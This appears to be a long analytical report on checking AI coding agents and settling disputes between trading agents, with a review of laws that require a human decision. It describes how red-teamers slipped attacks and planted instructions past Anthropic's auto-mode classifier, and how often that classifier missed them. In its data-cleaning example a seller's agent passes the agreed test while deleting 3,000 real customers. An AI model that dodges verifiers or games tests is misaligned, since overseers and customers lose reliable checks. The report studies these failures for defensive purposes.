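A judge may also be too lenient towards a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the test with known answers (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

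Such favouritism is easy to overestimate, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may simply be recognising better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. In all four model families they tested, the judge from the same family favoured those answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges seemed to prefer text they found predictable, which statistically explained much of the effect. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

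Those models date from 2024. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, used recent leading models as judges and found no strong pattern of favouritism. It is therefore unclear how much today's best verifiers favour agents from their own developer.

A verifier from another developer can catch some errors that one from the agent's own developer would miss, and it reduces the risk that favouritism or one company's faulty update affects both the agent and its verifier. But it isn't an independent second opinion, so agreement between two such verifiers is not strong evidence that an action is safe. Giving the verifier different evidence would probably help more than changing its developer. Two models that read the same misleading command may both accept it, but checking what the command did could expose the mistake.

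### Outside tests of auto mode

Attackers can sometimes get harmful actions past a model verifier, so tests that cover only honest mistakes overstate its protection. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the verifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

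Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would have missed about 8%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the 7% rate doesn't apply to real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. It doesn't say how many attacks there were, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

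A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the 3/*n* rule, the true success rate for similar attacks is below about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, and if all ten always had the same result, the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The attacks also succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence about the verifier.

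*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far less favourable result. The researchers wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the four tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build files. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. The counts below are derived from the figures in these two sources.

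| | Actions | Unauthorised | Unauthorised but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by the classifier** | 160 | 91 | 64 (70%) |
| **File edits that skip the classifier** | 93 | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| **All actions** | 253 | 142 | 115 (81%) |

The 81% figure is higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because it includes edits to project files, which skip the classifier and made up 51 of the 115 misses. Agents often edited files because the usual command-line program wasn't available, so such edits may be less common on a normal system. But they had the same effect as commands that the classifier would have reviewed.

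The classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. Chance can't explain the gap, because the interval around Anthropic's figure extends only to about 30%. The cases were probably much harder. Someone had already recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as wrong, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. A model labelled the actions and people verified its labels, but people can disagree about whether a vague request covers an action. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

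The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these requests a block did not indicate whether the user had given permission. Machine Heart reports that the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked, which fits Anthropic's own finding that it is better at detecting danger than at detecting consent.

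Neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since both tests. Only an audit of randomly chosen actions from real sessions could measure that rate, and Anthropic has not published such an audit.

### Auditing the arbiter

Most of these checks rely on people's labels, so the people need checking too. An organisation can start by testing their consistency, either by giving an arbiter the same case again some weeks later or by giving it to two arbiters who don't see each other's answers. It can also change the order of the options, as Awuni and colleagues did with model judges, and count how often the decision changes.

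A high rate of agreement between arbiters can be misleading. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two reviewers both pass 85 of 100 cases, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.44. If both reviewers pass everything, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. The cases used to compare arbiters should therefore include plenty of harmful ones.

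Careful people also disagree on difficult questions. Awuni and colleagues asked three language researchers to compare 400 pairs of chatbot answers and excluded one for failing preset quality criteria. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. Arbiters who decide questions of permission may agree more or less often, and a company would have to measure their agreement to find out.

Auditors also make mistakes. *Soei* (2026) describes a rule-based classifier that labels whether a coding agent checked its work after the last edit. To find its errors, the first author inspected random samples of 30 labelled episodes and revised the rules several times. The author at first dismissed some genuine checks because they didn't look like tests, and later mistook copying a file to a server for running it. Neither error was visible in the overall rates, and the author found them only by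 rereading individual records. Even if an audit of 30 episodes found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

The rate at which a second reviewer reverses an arbiter's decisions is also worth recording, but a low rate may mean either that the arbiter decides well or that the second reviewer accepts every decision. If reviews happen only when someone appeals, they will mostly concern refusals, because the user who wanted an action has no reason to appeal its approval. A random sample of the arbiter's approvals should therefore go to a second person who doesn't know the first decision.

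When an arbiter overturns a verifier's decision, the organisation should keep the case and rerun it as a test whenever the verifier changes. The record should include the evidence each of them had, because the arbiter may have had information the verifier lacked. In the branch case, an arbiter might approve the deletion of all fourteen branches after phoning the colleague on leave. The correct result for the original evidence is still to escalate, because a verifier adjusted to allow such deletions would approve them without the phone call.

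The arbiter may also have been wrong. Before a ruling becomes a test case, a second arbiter should decide the same case without seeing the first ruling. If they disagree, the organisation can keep the case as a disputed example, but it shouldn't use either ruling as evidence that the verifier made an error until someone has settled what the policy requires.

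## Disputes between parties whose agents trade with each other

Two companies whose agents trade with each other have no shared manager, and neither has much reason to trust the other's verifier. They need to agree beforehand on who holds the money during a dispute and whose decision ends it.

Suppose a retailer wants to post a catalogue to every customer. Its agent offers another company's agent $200 to remove duplicates from a list of 40,000 names. The agents agree on an automated test that requires every row to have a postal address and no two rows to share an email address. The seller's agent keeps one row for each email address and deletes the rest, so the file passes. But couples and colleagues often share an email address, so the agent has also removed 3,000 real customers from the list.

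The retailer and the seller agree on every fact, including which rows the agent deleted and that the file passed the test, so repeatedly halving the work to find a disputed step would find nothing. They disagree about whether passing was enough to earn the $200.

If the retailer has already paid, the seller has little reason to reopen the job. If payment comes after delivery, the retailer can keep the file and refuse to pay. The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until someone decides who should get it.

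### One evaluator and no appeal

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for escrow on Ethereum, a blockchain whose programs can hold money. The retailer's agent would create a job that names the seller, an expiry time and an evaluator, then deposit the $200. The seller would submit a reference to the finished file. The evaluator would either mark the job complete, which pays the seller, or reject it, which refunds the retailer. The retailer can't withdraw the money after depositing it, and neither side can appeal.

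The result depends on who the evaluator is. A program that runs the agreed test would mark the job complete, and the retailer would pay for a list it can't use. The standard also allows the retailer to be its own evaluator, in which case it could reject the job, recover the $200 and keep the file if it already had it. A third party might consider what the list was for, but the buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job, so a seller who distrusts the choice can only decline the work. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes. For valuable jobs, they recommend relying on the evaluator's reputation or on a deposit it could lose.

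Developers have suggested ways to make the evaluator more trustworthy. In a forum thread about the proposal, also called *ERC-8183*, one participant describes assigning evaluators at random from those who have put up a deposit, so that a buyer can't choose its own judge. Another participant tested an evaluator made of three models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two accepted the work and one rejected it for insufficient evidence. The evaluator rejected the job because that level of agreement was below the participant's threshold. Disagreement between judges is a good reason to ask a person, but under this design it led to a final decision against the seller.

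A third participant in the *ERC-8183* thread runs a small system called Idios, in which the seller and the arbitrators also put up deposits. Arbitrators who vote with the winning side share the fee. The developer first said that far fewer disputes happened as a result, then withdrew the claim because the system was too small to have a meaningful dispute rate. Idios gives arbitrators only fingerprints of the specification and the delivered file, so any real evidence has to reach them some other way.

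### Proof of delivery and proof of satisfaction

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which starts from the problem in the retailer's case. A signed record can prove that an agent delivered a file, but not that the file was what the buyer needed. The protocol therefore has code settle "cryptographic" disputes, such as those over a broken signature, an expired authorisation or an action outside the agreed scope, while arbitrators settle "semantic" disputes, such as those over an unclear specification or poor quality.

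Stone's protocol is one person's proposal, an individual Internet-Draft with no standards status that expires on 8 March 2027. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The protocol covers only trade between US businesses. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, was due to expire on 17 April 2026.

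Stone's draft contains two rules that conflict in the data-cleaning case. Under one, arbitrators must hear disputes over work that is "formally compliant but unfit" for the buyer's purpose, so the retailer would get a hearing. Under the other, a dispute resolves automatically if the delivery passed every check, so the seller would presumably get the money without a hearing. The retailer could avoid the conflict by adding a "human review required" check, which sends any dispute to arbitration, but its agent would have to anticipate that the other checks might not be enough.

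An agent can't start a dispute under the protocol. It can only flag a problem to its principal, who then has 72 hours to file a claim on a smaller deal or 14 days on a larger one. After that, the flag stays in the log but can no longer support a claim. Barring agents from filing keeps the legal dispute between the two companies and stops their agents from flooding arbitrators with claims. It also makes the buyer's protection depend on somebody reading the flag in time, though a principal can authorise a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file instead.

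Each principal accepts a list of possible arbitrators before its agent starts trading, and software draws a panel from the list at random. Agreeing early is sensible because once a dispute begins, each side will favour whichever arbitrator seems likely to help it. In the first version, however, Stone's own company, SwarmSync, would compile the list. Panels of AI arbitrators would decide cases worth up to $1,000, including the $200 job, with a target of four hours. People would decide larger cases within 24 hours.

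Either side could appeal to a new panel of five for one and a half times the original fee. Parties to smaller deals have 12 hours to appeal, so a ruling issued on a Friday evening could become final before anyone returned to the office.

Stone illustrates the process with a $250 hotel booking. A small business asks its agent to book a room in "Portland" and the agent picks Maine instead of Oregon. The AI panel decides that the instruction was ambiguous and refunds 70% of the price. The business gets $175 back but loses half of its $25 filing fee, leaving it with $162.50.

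There seems to be little reason for the hotel to bear most of this loss, since the buyer's own agent made the mistake and nothing in the example suggests that the hotel supplied the wrong room. The dispute is between the buyer and its own agent, but the protocol treats it as one between two companies because only a counterparty's money is in escrow. A better process would first check whether the other party did anything wrong.

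### Escalation by challenge

Stone's protocol uses escalation by challenge, in which a result stands unless someone contests it within a set time and pays a fee or deposit. The parties decide when a case needs a person, whereas in the systems for coding agents a verifier or a count of refusals usually determines this. Leaving the decision to the parties can work well because the retailer knows what the list was for, and no arbitrator has to spend time on deals that satisfied both sides.

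The method needs a rule for silence, and the designs have different rules depending on who fails to respond.

| Design | Who doesn't respond | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Stone's protocol** | The buyer | The seller gets paid |
| **ERC-8183** | The evaluator | Anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer after the job expires |
| **Stone's protocol** | The arbitrators | One table specifies a refund, but the text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel |
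| **Idios** | The arbitrators | Each side gets its own money back, but the buyer loses the fee for filing |

Under ERC-8183, a retailer that is its own evaluator can get its money back by doing nothing, even if the work was perfect. Under Stone's protocol, a seller gets paid for bad work if the buyer doesn't notice within 72 hours. That limit is reasonable for a fault that appears on opening the file, but too short for one that appears only in use. For example, the retailer might not learn that 3,000 customers are missing until they complain that no catalogue has arrived.

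The rule for arbitrators who don't respond in time matters because either side might benefit from delay. If a missed deadline automatically refunded the buyer, a dishonest buyer could try to overload the panel. Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow for this reason, so the table in the draft presumably needs correcting.

### When a claim is worth filing

A company that acts only in its financial interest will contest a result if it expects to gain more than it spends. Let *V* be the amount it would recover, *p* its chance of winning, *F* the filing fee and *t* the cost of preparing the claim. If the winner gets the fee back and the loser forfeits it, the expected net gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *t*. The company will therefore file when *p* is greater than (*F* + *t*)/(*V* + *F*).

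Stone sets the fee at 10% of the price, with a minimum of $1. The table shows the lowest chance of winning at which a claim for a full refund is worth filing, for different staff costs. It leaves out the 2% of the price that the losing side also pays the arbitrators, but including this would change the results only slightly.

| Price | Fee | No staff time | $10 of staff time | $50 of staff time |
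|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | $1 | 17% | Never | Never |
| **$20** | $2 | 9% | 55% | Never |
| **$200** | $20 | 9% | 14% | 32% |
| **$900** | $90 | 9% | 10% | 14% |

If preparing the claim takes an hour of a manager's time at $50, the retailer should file if it has at least a 32% chance of recovering the whole $200. Under Stone's rules, a party that loses after presenting new evidence forfeits only half of its fee, which lowers the threshold to 29%. But the retailer may expect at best a ruling like the one in the hotel case, with 70% of the price refunded and half of the fee lost. It would need about a 47% chance of that ruling to justify filing if it would forfeit the whole fee on losing.

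Small valid claims go unfiled mainly because filing takes staff time. On a $20 job, an hour of a manager's time costs more than the refund, even if the buyer is certain to win and gets its fee back. A seller could do a thousand such jobs badly, collect $20,000 and never face a claim. A low dispute rate therefore doesn't show that buyers are satisfied. To find out whether they are, a marketplace would have to audit a sample of uncontested jobs.

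Letting agents file claims themselves would cut the cost of staff time almost to zero. Valid small claims would then be worth filing, but so would weak ones, since any claim with more than a one in 11 chance of success would make money on average. The operator would need higher fees or more arbitrators. A refundable fee would work better than a non-refundable one because it falls mostly on parties who lose.

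To prevent harassment, Stone also suggests limiting each company's claims to 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days. Read literally, this would bar a company with fewer than 200 transactions from filing. Smaller buyers would need an exception, because one bad deal could matter more to them than to a company that makes thousands.

### Kleros's juries and appeals

Kleros, a dispute service that runs on Ethereum, uses jurors who are strangers to both sides. Anyone can volunteer by depositing Kleros's own digital tokens. A program draws jurors at random, and those who deposit more are more likely to be chosen. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those whose votes match the final ruling receive a fee and a share of the tokens that the other jurors lose.

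These payments rely on the assumption that jurors who can't coordinate will vote for the answer they expect others to reach, and that the most obvious answer is usually right. The assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether a parcel arrived. It is weaker in the data-cleaning case, where the most obvious fact is that the file passed its test. A juror who studies the list and decides that the retailer is right will lose tokens if the others vote on the test result alone. Stone claims that about 40% of Kleros's cases depend on unclear specifications. The draft gives no data for this figure, but if it is roughly right, such questions are common.

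A losing party can appeal to a larger jury, normally with twice as many jurors plus one, so a jury of three would lead to juries of seven and then 15. Bribing the first jury therefore does little for a dishonest party unless it can also win before the larger ones. But if the fee per juror stays the same, each appeal costs more than twice as much as the previous round. For example, if each juror were paid $20, the first hearing would cost $60, the first appeal $140 and the second $300, a total of $500 for a dispute over $200.

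Arbitova's *The arbiter*, a page about a competing service, puts the minimum cost of a case in Kleros's second version at about $60. If that fee were not refundable, nobody would have a financial reason to file a claim for less than $60. The retailer would need at least a 30% chance of winning to break even, assuming the case cost nothing to prepare.

### Arbitova's confidence rule

Arbitova avoids the cost of a jury by having Claude decide the cases in which it reports high confidence. When a buyer opens a dispute, Claude reads the agreed criteria, the delivery and the buyer's complaint, then proposes how to divide the money and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, a human reviews the case before any money moves. Otherwise, Claude's decision can stand without human review.

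The rule depends on how well the model's confidence scores match its accuracy. It sends no case scored at 0.9 to a person. If the model is right in 90 of every 100 such cases, ten unreviewed rulings will be wrong, but if it is right in only 70, 30 will be wrong. A model that gave every case 0.9 would never trigger a review. Arbitova gives no evidence that its scores are calibrated, and a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as Jung and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4-turbo.

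The confidence threshold for sending a dispute to a person should depend on the amount at stake, even when the confidence score is well calibrated. Under the simple rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe, which assumes that the human reviewer is always right, a threshold of 0.85 is correct when a review costs 15% as much as an error. If a review costs $20, that threshold is correct only when an error costs about $133. An error in a $5 dispute costs less than the review, so no confidence score would justify sending it to a person. A $5,000 dispute should go to a person unless the model's confidence is at least 99.6%.

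A confidence score may also miss the problem in the data-cleaning case. The file meets every written criterion, so a model could be very confident that the seller should be paid, even though the retailer's complaint is that the criteria were wrong. A rule that sent every claim about fitness for purpose to a person would handle such cases better, at least where the amount in dispute justified the cost of review.

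Arbitova's team operates the arbiter, and the only appeal is a message to that team on GitHub. If the team agrees that a ruling was wrong, it may compensate the loser from its fee income, but it can't reverse the payment. Arbitova argues that using a single known arbiter is simpler and more honest than claiming to be decentralised before the system has handled real disputes. It also publishes the reasoning and confidence score for each ruling. Once there are enough rulings, outsiders could ask people to judge a sample of the same disputes and measure how often the model was right at each confidence score.

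### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers private dispute resolution, uses a model to prepare cases but leaves every decision to a person. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe the process:

1. Both sides agree to use the system and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
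2. The AI system summarises each submission, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The system writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it.
4. A human arbitrator reads the account and the comments, then confirms or edits the list of issues for the system to analyse.
5. The system analyses the issues and takes the arbitrator's feedback, then drafts a decision, called an award.
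6. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

The parties' review is the most useful part of this process for a case like the retailer's. A summary might describe the job as "remove rows with duplicate email addresses". The retailer could correct it to "produce a list with one entry for each customer", and the seller could reply that nobody had told its agent this. The human arbitrator would then know, before considering the outcome, that the parties disagreed about the purpose of the job. Arbitova's description of its process includes no step in which the parties check the model's understanding.

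The parties can correct the system's misunderstandings of their submissions, but they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the human arbitrator can catch mistakes in that reasoning. The American Arbitration Association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting them in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

That safeguard is vulnerable to automation bias, because the arbitrator receives a complete draft. The AAA could measure the effect by asking arbitrators for a provisional decision before they open the draft, or by planting errors in test drafts.

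The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator opened in November 2025 only for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By May 2026 it accepted claims of up to $25,000, and the AAA planned to add insurance disputes between healthcare providers and the companies that pay them. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. That training may help less with disputes between software agents.

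The AAA's estimates of the savings come from its own tests. In October 2025, before the system opened, it reported that cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its website now puts the cost savings at 35% to 45% and attributes the figures to "early results". According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the AAA also projected that a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a 40% to 50% reduction, about twice what the AAA reported from its tests. None of these figures shows whether the decisions are as accurate as those in ordinary arbitration.

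### Proposals and real caseloads

Kleros is the only one of these systems with a substantial record of binding decisions. It has resolved disputes for several years, although many concerned whether an entry belonged in a public list rather than whether an agent had done its job. The AAA has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, but those cases are little evidence of how well its AI Arbitrator works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. A party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree after a dispute has begun.

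The designs for trade between agents have even less of a track record. ERC-8183 was still a draft in November 2026. The developer of the three-model evaluator had put it on a live network, but another ERC-8183 participant still had its evaluator on a test network and was waiting for an outside audit. Arbitova was also only on a test network in June 2026.

Stone says the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol needs a 90-day trial before general use, to test whether buyers write enough checks for code to settle at least 60% of disputes and whether fewer than 2% of claims are frivolous. There is serious doubt that buyers will write enough checks. Two of the agents in a brainstorming session that Stone used to design the protocol put the chance that a typical contract would have adequate checks at 35–45% and 25%. These are guesses, but the data-cleaning job shows how easily two agents can agree on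 a test that leaves out the buyer's purpose.

Companies whose agents already trade can instead name a conventional forum in their contracts. In July 2026, the AAA announced a panel of human arbitrators for digital disputes, including those over purchases by agents (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*). The association also supports the Legal Context Protocol, which ties a payment to a fingerprint of the terms that applied to it. According to the National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*, the parties can use it before they trade to identify the governing law and how they prefer to resolve disputes. The protocol would help prove what the agents agreed to, but not what the retailer meant.

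A human arbitrator would cost far too much for a dispute over $200. The retailer would do better to have a person read the test before the agent deposits the money. Someone who knew that the list was for posting catalogues might notice in a minute that customers can share an email address. A retailer that buys many such jobs could have a person approve one test and then reuse it for all of them.

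## Where the law requires a human decision

The retailer can decide for itself whether someone should read the test, because it is risking its own $200. If its agent turned down a loan applicant or dismissed an employee, the law in some places would require a person to be involved in the decision.

These laws require a person's involvement based on the type of decision and its effect on somebody, regardless of the verifier's confidence score. EU law would restrict a lender's automatic refusal even if its model put the applicant's chance of default at 99.9%. In the branch case, neither the EU's rules on automated decisions nor California's would require the verifier to ask anyone, even if it couldn't determine what "clean up" meant. A designer therefore has to check whether the law permits software to make the decision before comparing the drawbacks of allowing, blocking and asking.

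The EU rule on automated decisions is only partly about accuracy. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing links the rule to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On that view, an applicant is entitled to have a person consider the application, even if the person makes more mistakes than the model.

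### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions about a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit, that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK regulator's guidance on the British version of Article 22, explains that tailored advertising is usually not covered because its effect is too small.

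According to *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* on GDPR.eu, a company may still make such a decision automatically if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

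A company might try to avoid the article by placing an employee between the model and the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

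According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the dispute was over whether SCHUFA's score was a "decision". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the scores automatically or that refusing credit was the kind of outcome the article covers. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left with a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that denied having decided anything.

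The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. A company therefore has to check whether an exception applies before anyone complains. The ruling didn't settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

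The judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another, but its reasoning also poses a problem for any organisation whose staff nearly always confirm what a verifier recommends. The judgment set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance. Suppose a lender refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. If it also refuses 95% of applicants with similar incomes and debts but acceptable scores, the score makes little difference. If it refuses only 20% of them, the score effectively determines the decision.

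The article doesn't define human involvement, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines show how regulators are likely to interpret the law, but they don't bind courts.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change doesn't appear to have become law. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, reproduces the original 2016 wording and lists it as still in force in the EU.

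### Asking for a person afterwards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now make most decisions with significant effects this way, without relying on one of the three EU exceptions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

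The British test depends largely on the word "meaningful", which the Act barely explains. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics. A minister can make regulations that classify particular arrangements as meaningful or not. Under the ICO's more specific guidance on AI, which was written for the old article, reviewers should consider all the available data, weigh the recommendation actively and be able to reject it. If they routinely agree and can't show that they assessed each case, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

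A lender can therefore refuse a British applicant automatically and provide a human reviewer only if the applicant asks. This costs far less than reviewing every refusal, but it helps only applicants who know they have the right to ask and have the energy to use it. Companies also have less reason to add a reviewer beforehand, because they can still make the decision if it counts as "solely automated".

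The EU's Digital Services Act allows online platforms to use software to remove a post or suspend an account without a person's approval. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. People who reported content that the platform left up can also complain. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

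Article 17 of the Act requires platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons, including any use of automated tools in the decision. Users need this notice before they can complain, and the colleague on leave had no such notice.

The supervision requirement could mean that a qualified employee reads every complaint, or that the employee checks a few of the hundreds of answers that software drafts each hour. Under the second reading, a person may never look at a given user's complaint. The wording supports an argument for either reading, so a platform that wants to be safe should have someone read each complaint.

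### Oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and helping judges or arbitrators apply the law. An ordinary coding agent isn't among them. As with the GDPR, whether the rule applies depends on how a system is used.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each output. It requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

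- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since many people in the studies of permission prompts approved harmful actions despite being asked to supervise the agent. A developer that meets the requirement with an on-screen warning may therefore change very little. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

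A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Like model judges, the two people will probably share some errors, because they look at the same pair of faces. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, both will accept 4% when their errors are independent, but 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second should help, and the word "separately" gives an organisation good reason to do so.

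The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, so the protection could be missing where a false match does the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the postponement doesn't allow a lender to remove its human reviewers.

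### Firing decisions in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, but they may rely "primarily" on one if a person reviews and corroborates its output, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

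The bill's official digest, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), gives a start date of 1 July 2027. An employer that relied primarily on such a system must give the employee a written notice. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the notice must disclose that reliance, state that a person corroborated the output and name a contact. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

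If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. For example, a manager can't note the reviewer's objection and still dismiss the employee based on the output.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the information behind it or with other material, such as personnel records and witness interviews. A reviewer who checks only the original information can miss errors in it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because a scanner recorded no activity for two hours. If the scanner was broken, its log will still show the two-hour gap, and the reviewer may consider the output corroborated. Talking to a colleague might reveal the fault.

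A stricter earlier version of the bill, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer whenever an employer used such a system, even just to assist with the decision. The final law requires corroboration only if the employer relied "primarily" on the system, and employers will usually be the first to judge whether they did. An employer that briefly consulted a personnel file could claim that it relied mainly on the file.

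Enforcement is also limited. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can act against an employer through a civil penalty of $500 per violation and other remedies. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. If a proper review costs $50 in a manager's time, an employer that considered only the penalty would skip the review unless its chance of being penalised exceeded 10%. The penalty alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though the other remedies and the fear of a lawsuit under existing employment law also discourage violations.

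### An arbitrator who didn't check the reasoning

A person can have full authority over a decision and still fail to make it. The Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award for this reason in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

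Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority in Montreal for a period when it had places available but no residents. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Their agreement allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but Osman's trade association did not send one until August 2024. The parties then chose an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as late.

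Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice requirement in a construction contract.

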